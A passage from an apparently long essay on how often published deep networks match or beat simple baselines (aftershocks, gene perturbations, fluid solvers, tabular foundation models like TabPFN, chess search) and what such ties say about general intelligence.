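The model depended heavily on the training data, which suggests it had not memorised the answers. It depended little on the paper, but on one task a single instruction in the documentation made a great difference. The instruction was to predict finger forces with a separate model for each person and each direction of movement. The baseline had a strength of 1.01 with this instruction, and 0.15 with the full text of the paper but not the instruction. A simple method can depend on somebody's understanding of the problem, as Deep Blue did.

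The comparison used published scores, and nobody reran the networks under the same conditions. In one case this slightly favoured the network, because its published score was the best of 488 versions that the original researchers had tried.

The formula can also make a baseline look better than it is. For the energies of certain carbon-chain molecules, the trivial predictor's typical error was 11.2 and the network's was 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 95% would have an error of about 0.80, three times the network's, which could make the baseline useless to a chemist. The formula can also mislead when the network itself predicts poorly. The published network for the speed at which enzymes work accounted for only about 21% of the variation, so a baseline could match it and still predict badly.

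### Aftershocks and electricity demand

Two older cases show how much the choice of baseline can matter. In 2018 DeVries and colleagues published a deep network in *Nature* that used 13,451 parameters to forecast where an earthquake's aftershocks would occur. They divided the surrounding rock into cells. For each cell, the network took in six numbers describing the estimated stress, plus the same six with a minus sign, and calculated the probability that the cell would contain aftershocks.

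The network scored 0.85 on AUC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks above a randomly chosen one without them. The classical method, based on Coulomb stress, scored 0.58, and random guessing would score 0.50. *Nature*'s news service reported that artificial intelligence had nailed the prediction of aftershocks.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reproduced the network and then replaced it with logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve to get a number between 0 and 1. With one measure of stress as its input and two parameters, it also scored 0.85. They then dropped stress altogether and used two quantities that seismologists can obtain soon after an earthquake, the distance *r* from the rupture and the average slip *d* along it, both in metres:

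*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*

If the average slip is one metre, the formula gives 0.71 for a cell 10 km from the rupture and 0.19 for a cell 100 km away. It scored 0.86.

With Coulomb stress as the baseline, the baseline strength is (0.58 − 0.50)/(0.85 − 0.50), or 0.23, and the network looks like a breakthrough, but with the two-parameter model the strength is 1, because that model scores about as well as the network. Several of the same researchers had reported scores of about 0.85 for simple measures of stress in 2017, a year before the network appeared.

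Forecasting quantities that change over time, such as electricity demand, produced a similar result. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2023), Zeng and colleagues tested transformers designed for long-range forecasting. According to Ellington and colleagues, single-layer linear models outperformed these transformers across nine datasets.

A one-layer linear model predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. To forecast the next 24 hours from the last 96, it needs 96 weights for each forecast hour, or 2,304 in total. Such a model can be enough when a series mostly repeats itself. For example, demand at noon tomorrow will probably be close to demand at noon today, adjusted for any recent trend, and a weighted sum can express both the daily pattern and the trend.

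### Predicting what a gene does

Biologists can turn a gene up or down in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can't try every combination, so they want to predict the results. Several groups have built foundation models for cells by training networks on measurements from millions of cells, hoping they would learn how genes affect one another. Large language models are built on a similar hope, so this is a better test of the method hypothesis than most narrow tasks.

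Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with very crude rules for predicting the effects of gene perturbations. Three of the foundation models had not been designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear layer that turned the models' output into predictions.

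One dataset recorded what happened when experimenters turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then predicted the other 62 pairs. The main baseline added the separate effects:

predicted change for A and B together = change for A alone + change for B alone

If gene A alone raises another gene's activity by 0.5 on a logarithmic scale and gene B alone raises it by 0.3, the additive rule predicts that the two together will raise it by 0.8. It uses no data from the pairs, yet all seven networks had substantially larger errors than the rule.

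The additive rule only sums the effects of single genes, so it can't predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions in the data. The networks were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change.

The researchers also tested genes absent from the training data. None of the networks consistently beat a linear model, or even a rule that always predicts the average of the effects seen in training. The best predictor was a linear model trained on experiments on a different type of cell. The researchers had asked the networks' developers to check the code, to guard against mistakes in running the networks.

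The main reply came from Miller and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They attribute the deep networks' poor results to the way predictions were scored. On a well-calibrated measure, a prediction known to be good scores clearly better than one known to be uninformative. They examined 13 measures on 14 datasets and found that common ones, such as the mean squared error, often fail this check. On the well-calibrated measures, deep networks beat the average, the no-change rule and linear models, and sometimes the additive rule.

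Faulty measures can also make networks look better than they are. General differences between altered and unaltered cells inflate one popular score, according to 2025 slides from EMBL, the European molecular biology laboratory where Huber works. *Systema*, a testing framework designed to correct for such differences, includes a comparison on ten datasets in which simple averages did about as well as three deep networks. A review of the field, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as still open.

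Public competitions have since tested a much wider range of methods. The Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, ran its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025, and more than 300 teams made final submissions. According to Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on every measure, and almost all had a higher average error than the baseline. The winning team combined a deep network with simple statistics, including how often each gene had responded in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a model first described in 1970 came 15th. Lapierre's *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* reports that a simple regression came 38th out of more than 1,200 entries.

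The 2026 challenge was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the task as predicting the effects of switching off genes in six types of cell, given only measurements of the unaltered cells. Teams could train on any data. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA-sequencing machines, won in November and credited its own data collection, the Billion Cell Atlas. A Chinese news report, DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), says in its headline that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers. This fits the finding that a linear model with data from the right kind of experiment outperformed networks trained on millions of unaltered cells.

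Two papers from the same month suggest simple baselines are still hard to beat. *OCCAM* (2026) introduces a deep model that led on 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but on only 5 of 12 once four simple baselines were included. For one type of cell, all five deep models had an average error more than ten times that of a baseline that predicted the average of the unaltered cells. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a simple linear baseline outperformed every deep variant on a widely used dataset.

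### How baselines come to be weak

Networks that lose to such simple rules are still published as advances, because the papers often compare them with weaker methods. The largest count of how often this happens comes from fluid mechanics. Engineers describe the flow of air or water with partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities change in space and time. Standard programs solve the equations approximately on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster.

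McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that had compared the speed of such a network with a standard solver's. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the network was better. Sixty of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements. These figures describe the field as of April 2023, when the search ended.

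One common fault was to compare a rough answer from the network with a precise one from the solver. The solver could also have given a rough answer quickly, so the comparison overstated the network's advantage. The other common fault was to choose an inefficient solver. The most cited paper in the review claimed a speed-up of up to 1,000 times over a solver working on a 64-by-64 grid. When McGreivy and Hakim used a 7-by-7 grid and a different solver, the advantage fell to 7 times. They reran ten papers' comparisons against stronger baselines, and the network lost in seven. They chose mostly highly cited papers about fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

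Specialists have spent decades improving these solvers, so a network's losing to them is weak evidence about generality. The review is more useful as a warning about published successes. If a paper would probably have reported a large speed-up whether or not the network was faster, the report is weak evidence that the network is good even at its own task.

Some baselines are weak because nobody has tuned them. Most methods have settings, such as the number of decision trees or how fast a network adjusts its parameters, and researchers tend to spend longer on the settings of the method they invented. Suppose 20 versions of a network are equally good, but chance moves each one's test score up or down by about one percentage point. Reporting only the best of the 20 gives the network an average advantage of almost two points over an equally good baseline that was tried once.

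Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, compared deep models with simple methods at generating artificial tables of data, such as medical records, realistic enough to train other programs on. Shrivastava gave every method the same 20 trials and chose the settings without looking at the test data. In 23 of 24 pairings of a deep model with a dataset, the deep model never beat the best simple method by more than chance variation at any training-set size. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026), in *Can AI be Easy?*, list similar cases from software engineering, where an elaborate method's published advantage shrank after somebody tuned a simpler rival. Tree-based models also perform well against neural networks on ordinary tables of data.

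A comparison can also omit the method that would have won, as the aftershock paper did, or include a version of it that can't win. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that the linear model in one foundation model's original tests had apparently been set up to predict no change for any unseen gene. Another network in those tests was not designed to predict the effects of unseen genes.

Selective reporting makes matters worse, because people who read only abstracts would see most of the claimed advantages over standard solvers and few of the cases where networks are slower. McGreivy and Hakim measured this by looking at physics-informed neural networks, a popular type that researchers know to be slower than standard solvers at this job. In a random sample of 60 papers that used them on fluid problems, only 5 mentioned their speed relative to standard solvers in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned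 it anywhere. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage put the comparison in the abstract.

McGreivy and Hakim attribute this to incentives more than dishonesty. Journals prefer positive results, and careers in the field depend on machine learning being useful. Choosing a good solver also takes expertise that many machine-learning researchers lack. The literature does not reliably correct itself either, because researchers cite findings that fail to replicate more often than findings that hold up (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023, *REFORMS*).

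### Where no simple method comes close

On some tasks the objection from simple baselines fails. The best-known scientific example is predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does. McGreivy and Hakim, though sceptical of deep learning's results on fluids, recommend the protein-folding competition CASP as a model for other sciences. They want challenges that standard methods can solve only with great effort or not at all, and whose solutions can be checked and would be valuable to scientists. Researchers who enter such a competition have little opportunity to choose a weak baseline.

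Menzies and colleagues favour simple methods. One of their programs, about 80 lines long, gets 85–95% of the way to the best known result on a large collection of software-tuning problems, using fewer than 100 labelled examples. But they do not expect their conclusions to hold for vision and speech, or for translation, summarising or writing code, which they think need the vast data behind language models.

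The six tasks on which Ellington and colleagues got strengths below 50% included predicting how strongly molecules stick to a catalyst and which mutations change a gene's activity. In all six, the program had to work from raw sequences, descriptions of structure or the positions of atoms. A simple method struggles with such inputs because nobody has picked out the relevant features for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because baselines came close to the published networks on several other tasks with similar inputs, including predicting how RNA folds. Some of the six scores also rest on only two successful attempts.

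A deep network's success is stronger evidence about general intelligence when simple methods fail badly at the same task, but perhaps only slightly stronger. Engineers designed AlphaFold around what they knew about proteins, and it can't do unrelated tasks such as translation. Its success is good evidence that deep learning can find complicated structure in data, but general intelligence also requires finding structure in unfamiliar domains without specialists adapting the design each time.

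A tie with a simple baseline may reflect a limit of the task rather than the network. If half the variation in an outcome is noise and the other half follows a straight line, no method can account for more than 50% of the variation. A linear model with enough data reaches that limit, so even a perfect network could only tie with it. Something like this may explain the aftershock results, where very different models all reached 0.85 or 0.86. Mignan and Broccardo suspect that uncertainty in the stress estimates limits how well any model can predict from them.

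Even when a deep network and a simple baseline tie at a low level, there may be more to learn from the data. *The Delta Gap* tests a method that predicts a gene's effect by copying the effects of the most similar genes in the training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the real changes when it selected similar genes without the true answers, and 0.59 when it used the true answers to select them. The training data therefore contained useful information that the method missed without the answers, and a better network might find it.

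Poor results on a narrow task can lead people to badly underestimate a design, and transformers are the clearest example. In a paper published in 2023, they did worse than one-layer linear models at forecasting tasks such as predicting electricity demand. GPT-4, which is also a transformer, came out the same year.

Opus 5, itself a deep network, was the only system that worked on all 36 of Ellington and colleagues' tasks. The same trained model wrote these baselines for eight scientific fields, whereas GPT-2 had needed separate training for each kind of text. This is better evidence of breadth than any of the published networks provides. A sceptic could still say that Opus 5 used one skill, programming, 36 times, since more than half of the programs that produced a score relied on the same kind of decision trees.

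## Pretrained transformers against decision trees and classical classifiers

Most of the networks that simple baselines matched had only one job. A tie may mean something different when the network is a pretrained model, trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. Suppose a small decision tree and a large transformer both detect spam with 96% accuracy. The tree can do nothing else. If nobody trained the transformer to detect spam, and it can also assess loan applications and spot faulty pumps, the equal scores don't reflect a large difference between them. A sceptic would answer that detecting spam must be easy if a small tree can do it, so the transformer's success is unsurprising.

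Tables of data are a good place to study such ties, because thousands are public and decision trees are at their strongest on them. Each row is a case, such as a borrower, and each column is a fact about it, such as income. The task is to predict one column from the others.

### How trees lost their lead on tables

Gradient-boosted trees, available in software libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM, were the usual method for tables for about two decades. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared them with neural networks on 45 medium-sized datasets, and the trees did better on average. *Evaluating SAP RPT-1 for Enterprise Business Process Prediction* (Lal, 2026) cites two of their explanations. Real tables often contain irregular relations, such as an approval rule that changes abruptly at a certain income, which a tree can represent with a cut-off. They also often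 contain columns that are irrelevant to the answer, which a tree does not use.

The networks in that comparison learned each table from scratch. TabPFN, a transformer from the company Prior Labs, does all its training beforehand, on artificial tables. (Grinsztajn has since become the first-named author of one of its technical reports.) Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, describe how to train a model of this kind:

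1. A program draws a random causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and gives each effect a random formula. The formula may be a small neural network, a decision tree or a smooth curve.
2. The program feeds in random numbers and works through the graph from causes to effects to produce the rows of a table. It keeps some of the variables as columns and makes another the answer.
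3. It hides the answers in some of the rows. The network takes in the whole table and predicts the hidden answers.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, and the program draws a new graph.

The first TabPFN was trained on millions of such tables, and a rival model, TabFM, was trained on hundreds of millions, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

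After that the weights stay fixed. Given 1,000 past borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows and 50 new applicants, TabPFN takes in all 1,050 rows and outputs 50 predictions in a single pass. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input with no change to its weights. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes three stages. The network summarises each column, compresses each row into one list of numbers, and then uses attention to compare the new rows with the labelled ones. For classification, the last step is a weighted vote:

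probability of default = sum over past borrowers of (attention weight × outcome), where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment

If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the predicted probability of default is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The nearest-neighbour method, a classical classifier, also predicts from similar cases, but a person chooses how it measures similarity, whereas TabPFN learned its measure from the artificial tables it was trained on.

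*TabPFN* (2025), a paper for statisticians, interprets the result as approximate Bayesian inference. If the labelled rows fit both a straight line and a gentle curve, the best prediction is an average of the two, weighted by how plausible each is. Training on millions of random formulas pushes the network towards such averages. TabPFN sometimes outperformed LASSO, a form of linear regression that ignores most columns, even on data that met LASSO's assumptions exactly.

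The artificial tables also contain much human knowledge. Bouadi and colleagues kept the network design, training method and computing budget the same and changed only the tables, adding missing values, extreme values and misleading columns, and accuracy on real data improved substantially. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner needs a bias that suits its problems. Here, people write much of that bias into the program that generates the tables.

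### The standing in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported that the model beat XGBoost on every classification dataset with up to 10,000 rows in TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and on 87% of the larger ones. XGBoost ran with its default settings, which makes it a fairly weak baseline, but TabPFN-2.5 also outperformed tuned trees. In May 2026, TabPFN-3 beat trees tuned for eight hours, on tables of up to a million rows. In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranked the newest version first among 89 methods on TabArena.

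AutoGluon, which tries many kinds of model on a table and combines the best, is close to the architecture search that George proposed as a rival to GPT-2. TabPFN-2.5 matched the accuracy that AutoGluon reached in four hours. TabPFN-3.5 beat a later version of AutoGluon by 130 Elo points in a fifth of the time. Elo scores are calculated from wins and losses between methods across datasets, and a 130-point lead corresponds to winning about 68% of the time. But these times exclude pretraining, and the AutoGluon that TabPFN-2.5 matched already included an earlier TabPFN among its models.

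Prior Labs sells the model it was testing, and the largest outside comparison had more even results. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,030 datasets and ran each method with default settings. The second version of TabPFN, from 2025, could handle 1,815 of them. It had the best score on 34.5% of these, other neural networks on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%. These shares understate TabPFN's performance, because the comparison used each family's best score on each dataset, and the tree family had three models while TabPFN was alone in its own. TabPFN had the best average rank of any single method. It did best on small tables, averaging about 2,800 rows, while the trees kept an advantage on data with lopsided distributions, such as incomes.

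Trees have improved as well. *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, November 2026) used 4,000 artificial tables of the kind that TabPFN trains on to choose good settings for LightGBM. With those settings and some automatically built extra columns, LightGBM ranked 7th of 58 methods on BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, ahead of TabPFN-3 and behind six other pretrained models. It took 4.4 milliseconds to make a single prediction, while TabPFN-3 took between 243 and 3,308. Some of what pretraining supplies is therefore knowledge about tables in general, which people can also pass on to trees.

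BeyondArena includes tests in which the new cases come from a hospital or country absent from the labelled rows, or from a later period. These tests are closer to the unfamiliar situations that general intelligence must handle. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but carefully tuned ordinary networks did better on those tests and on very large tables. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows, so table size may explain part of the gap.

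Other pretrained models have done worse. Lal tested the free version of a model from the software company SAP, pretrained on about three million real tables. In predicting which business records were sound, it scored 0.912 on AUC, the ranking measure used for the aftershock forecasts, compared with 0.948 for tuned XGBoost. The gap grew from 0.015 with 100 labelled rows to 0.036 with 2,048. The evidence is thin, since Lal worked alone and used simulated business data, but it suggests that pretraining on tables does not guarantee that a model will match tuned XGBoost.

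### Removing most of the layers

If trees do so well on tables, perhaps tables don't need a deep network at all. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested this on eight pretrained models and 171 classification datasets. Such models pass their data through a stack of 12 to 24 similar blocks. Cannistraci and Vogt took out a run of consecutive blocks and put a single linear formula in its place:

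output of the missing blocks ≈ *W* × input + *b*

Cannistraci and Vogt calculated *W* and *b* from at most 500 rows, without using the answers. Replacing half the blocks lowered the median AUC by no more than 0.002 in any model. TabFM with half its blocks still beat tuned trees and every other model at full depth. When the formula replaced all but one of TabPFN-3's 24 blocks, its AUC fell by 0.009 on a large set of hospital records. The removed blocks had contributed to the predictions, however. When the models were cut to one block without adding the formula, most did no better than guessing.

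Depth mattered more on some tasks. The largest average loss with one block was 0.128, on a dataset where a logical rule about the columns determines the answer. Predicting quantities was also harder than predicting classes. One-block TabPFN-3 accounted for 13 percentage points less of the variation in a typical dataset than the full model.

These results favour the sceptic's reading of a tie. If a linear formula can replace half of a transformer, most of these tasks don't require a long chain of reasoning, and a good score on them is poor evidence that a system can do such reasoning. A shallow network could still be broad, because the half-size models worked on nearly all the same tables. But the formula was specific to each table. In an experiment with a much smaller model, a formula calculated from artificial tables instead of the target table gave an AUC between 0.43 and 0.83, where guessing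 gets 0.5. So the extreme compression reduced the model's ability to handle a new task unaided.

### Digits, words and photographs

Researchers have also applied TabPFN to subjects its makers did not have in mind. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) used it on explosives and propellants, apparently for the first time, without changing its weights and in a fraction of the time XGBoost needed. The task was still prediction from a table, even though the subject was new.

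Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, went further and turned images and words into tables. An image of a handwritten digit became a row of 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A word became a row of up to 15 numbers, with *a* as 1 and *z* as 26. They gave TabPFN-3 labelled rows and had it classify new ones.

With 2,000 examples of each digit, TabPFN classified 98.6% correctly, better than LightGBM and slightly worse than a small convolutional network, even though it was not given information about which pixels were neighbours. It distinguished French from German words with 88.2% accuracy after 10,000 examples of each, about three percentage points below LightGBM, but it was more accurate than LightGBM with 100 or fewer examples of each. On small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, its accuracy was only 11.2%, compared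 with 1% for guessing.

The comparison with LightGBM casts doubt on Nakerst and colleagues' suggestion that training on causal graphs gave TabPFN a grasp of cause and effect that carries over to other kinds of task. LightGBM was not trained on causal graphs, yet it did better on the words once it had enough examples, so the task evidently doesn't require a grasp of causes. A simpler explanation is that TabPFN is a good all-purpose classifier for rows of numbers, as long as each number is informative on its own, which the pixels of a photograph are not.

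### Learning a function from examples

A more controlled experiment helps interpret TabPFN's abilities. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, with 9.5 million parameters, to work out an unknown function from examples in the input. For linear functions, each example was a list of 20 random numbers and their weighted sum. The weights were different in every prompt, and the transformer had to predict the sum for a new list.

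Least squares, the standard method for such problems, recovers the weights exactly from 20 examples. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It could not have been looking up the answer, because even the closest match to a new set of weights among the 32 million sets it was trained on would have given an error of about 0.2. Instead, the transformer had learned a procedure that works much like least squares.

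Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on random decision trees that apply four tests to each input. After 100 examples of a new tree, its error was 0.12, while the error of XGBoost, which also uses decision trees, was 0.62. Every test in the experiment checked only whether a number was positive or negative. The transformer could learn this from its training, but XGBoost did not have that information. When the researchers gave XGBoost the signs in place of the numbers, its error fell to 0.31. As a simple baseline, XGBoost had a strength of 0.43 with the numbers and 0.78 with the signs. Much of the transformer's lead came from training on millions of trees of the same type.

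The procedures also had limits. When the input numbers were three times as large as in training, the error on linear functions after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Such a change does not affect least squares. Each transformer handled only the type of function it had trained on, except that the one trained on small neural networks could also learn linear functions, though more slowly than least squares. So none of these transformers was a general system, but the experiment is good evidence that the transformer design can acquire a learning procedure, which bears on the method hypothesis.

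Language models are a different case, because their makers train them mainly to continue text. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 of them lists of numbers typed out as text, with labels such as "Feature 1" and "Output". In a typical test the model saw 50 examples and had to supply the next output. On a linear problem where only one of three inputs mattered, the average errors over 100 random datasets were:

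| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 2.58 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 5.32 |

The language models' lead over the decision trees is less impressive than it looks. Trees approximate a sloping line with a series of steps, and 50 examples allow only a rough approximation. The trees also ran with default settings. Linear regression was the right simple baseline, and it slightly outperformed the best language model.

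Curved functions were a harder test. On a standard problem that takes the square root of a combination of four inputs, Claude 3 Opus beat every classical method except a regression with polynomial terms. That formula dates from 1991 and could have been in the training text, so Vacareanu and colleagues also made up new ones. On the first, a line with ripples in it, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The language models did poorly on examples from random neural networks, although they generally still beat crude rules such as predicting the average. They seem to be good at the kinds of relations people write down, which fits the preference for short formulas that Goldblum and colleagues found in GPT-3.

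### Trees that write stories

Gan, Galanti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling*, reversed the usual comparison by testing boosted trees on a transformer's task, predicting the next word. Their program represents every word as a list of 100 numbers and averages the lists for the text so far, giving recent words more weight. If each word counts half as much as the one after it, the last word has a weight of 0.5 and the one before it 0.25. The trees use this average to predict the numbers for the next word, and the program adds the word whose numbers are closest to the prediction.

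They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and had GPT-4 grade its continuations out of 10:

| Writer | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees (0.3 million nodes) | 7.85 | 4.10 | 7.36 | 5.39 |
| Transformer (1 million parameters) | 4.42 | 2.70 | 6.32 | 3.65 |
| Transformer (33 million parameters) | 7.80 | 6.87 | 9.10 | 7.65 |

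The trees beat the smaller transformer on every measure and matched the larger one on grammar. The continuations were only 20 words long, which suits a method that combines all the earlier words into one average.

The 33-million-parameter transformer was well ahead of the trees on three of the four measures, and GPT-4 was ahead on all four. The usual objection is that trees wrote better stories than the one-million-parameter transformer, so its stories were no evidence of anything special about transformers. That is a fair criticism of the small network but a poor basis for judging the transformer design, because a comparison at one size doesn't show how the two methods compare when both are larger.

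Gan and colleagues also proved that decision trees producing text one step at a time can imitate any computer program with a fixed memory and running time. A tree that has to determine in a single step whether a string of 20 zeros and ones contains an even number of ones needs about a million end points, one for each possible string, but a tree that outputs a running answer after each digit can be tiny. Like universal approximation, this result doesn't guarantee that training would find such a tree. It does mean that nobody can rule out trees, or rule in transformers, based on what they could compute in principle.

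In a further test on four reasoning tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, Gan and colleagues trained a separate set of trees for each task on 200 examples. The trees averaged 63%, compared with 50% for guessing and 69% for PaLM, a large Google language model. When the trees received GPT-2's processed version of the text as input, they reached 77%. To beat PaLM, the trees needed separate training for each task and a pretrained transformer to process the text.

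### What a tie is worth

The sceptic is right about a tie on a single task, where the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The fact that the transformer wasn't trained for the task doesn't change this by itself, because 50 labelled examples in the input may be enough for almost any competent learner to do well on an easy task.

TabPFN and XGBoost are about equally broad on tables, since each is a single program that turns labelled rows into predictions on hundreds of them. XGBoost builds a new set of trees for each table, while TabPFN takes in the labelled rows without changing its weights. A run of ties across hundreds of tasks is harder to dismiss than a single tie, because one model that matches many specialists without retraining is roughly what generality would look like. But the specialists here are all sets of trees built by XGBoost, so the fair comparison is between TabPFN and the XGBoost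 program. Hardly anyone regards XGBoost as a step towards general intelligence, so matching its breadth on tables is little reason to regard TabPFN as one.

Prior Labs offers a tool that converts TabPFN-2.5 into a set of decision trees for a given table. The trees keep most of the model's accuracy on that table and run much faster, but only TabPFN-2.5 is useful for other tables, a difference that a score on one dataset can't show.

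How much breadth a model has shown depends on how far its tasks lie from its training:

| System | What it trained on | What it then did with no further training |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers of Garg and colleagues | Random functions of one type | New functions of that type |
| TabPFN | Artificial tables | Real tables; digits and, less well, words |
| Claude 3 and GPT-4 | Mainly text | Number problems, as well as work with text |
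| Boosted trees | Nothing in advance | Nothing; they train on each task |

A test that separates the two readings would measure breadth without task-specific training and report the resources used. The testers would fix the model's weights before choosing a varied set of tasks, including some unlike anything in its training data. Nobody would adapt the model to a task, as Cannistraci and Vogt's formula did. The rival methods would get the same labelled examples and proper tuning. If a simple program did as well on the whole set, the model's breadth would be unremarkable. If each task needed a different specialised method and the model matched them all, the easy-task explanation would fail, because no single simple method would work across the set.

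Pretraining time matters because pretraining moves work to an earlier stage without eliminating it. If pretraining takes *P* hours, and each new task then takes *c* hours with the pretrained model or *s* hours with a specialist, the pretrained model takes less time overall once the number of tasks exceeds *P* / (*s* − *c*). With 10,000 hours of pretraining, 4 hours to tune a specialist and 0.01 hours to run the pretrained model on a new table, that happens after about 2,500 tasks. A full account would add the computation for each prediction, which is far lower for trees, and the human effort of designing the artificial tables. Counting all of this fits both George's concern with training time and Chollet's definition of intelligence.

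TabPFN passes such a test on tabular data but fails it on photographs. The language models of 2024 do better. At regression, they beat every classical method on some problems and lost to the best one on others, and the same weights could also translate a letter or explain a poem, which no regression program can do. However, their training text must have contained many tables and formulas, so regression was not an entirely new task for them, and they were enormously expensive to train.

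In practice, a current language model can write a program to do the arithmetic. For example, more than half of the working programs that Claude Opus 5 wrote for Ellington and colleagues used boosted trees. A model that does this ties with a decision tree because it is running one, much as a statistician does. Any evidence of generality is then in how the model understood the problem, prepared the data and chose a suitable method, which the score doesn't measure.

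## Chess from Deep Blue to language models

Many people thought that chess required general intelligence, though few thought so about sorting the rows of a table into classes. Programmers have since built strong chess programs in several very different ways, and a program's skill is evidence of different things depending on where it came from.

### The belief that chess needs general intelligence

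In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Good players plan ahead, remember earlier games and weigh up positions. A computer could not avoid needing these skills by checking every possible position, since there are about 10⁴³, according to a 1950 estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon.

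In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought a program that strong would be generally intelligent, and if somebody asked it for a game, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

On this view, a machine becoming chess champion is very strong evidence that it has general intelligence. Suppose a system with general intelligence would become champion with probability 0.9, and a system without it with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is then 90, so becoming champion would raise the estimated probability that a machine has general intelligence from 10% to 91%.

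### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. It relied on game-tree search, using custom-built chips that examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Even that speed is not enough by itself, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately, leads to 30⁶ (729 million) positions.

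A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work without changing the result. Suppose the program has valued move B at 0 and is now examining move A. As soon as it finds a reply to A that is worth −5 to the program, it can abandon A, because the opponent could choose that reply, which makes A worse than B. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, a six-move search has to evaluate only about 54,000 positions.

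The program also has to score the positions where it stops looking. Deep Blue used a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

A toy version of Deep Blue's evaluation function might add 100 points for an extra pawn and 30 for a rook on an open file, and subtract 50 for an exposed king, so a side with all three would score 80. The real function had about 8,000 such features. Deep Blue's engineers chose them and set most of their weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

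Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, so 0.01 was far too low a probability that a system without general intelligence would beat a champion. If we raise it to 0.9, the likelihood ratio becomes 1, and a program's win over a champion doesn't change a 10% estimate that it has general intelligence. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) reports that measuring AI progress with chess became less common after 1997, until language models revived the practice.

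Some more recent figures show how much search contributes. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, list ratings for Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, when it may examine only a limited number of positions before each move:

| Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1978 |
| 100 | 2085 |
| 1,000 | 2597 |
| 3,000 | 2838 |

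An Elo rating predicts the share of points that a player will score against an opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400))

Stockfish searching 3,000 positions is rated 860 points higher than Stockfish searching 10, so it should score about 99% against it. Both versions evaluate positions the same way, so the whole difference comes from looking further ahead.

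### Whether a Deep Blue trains in minutes

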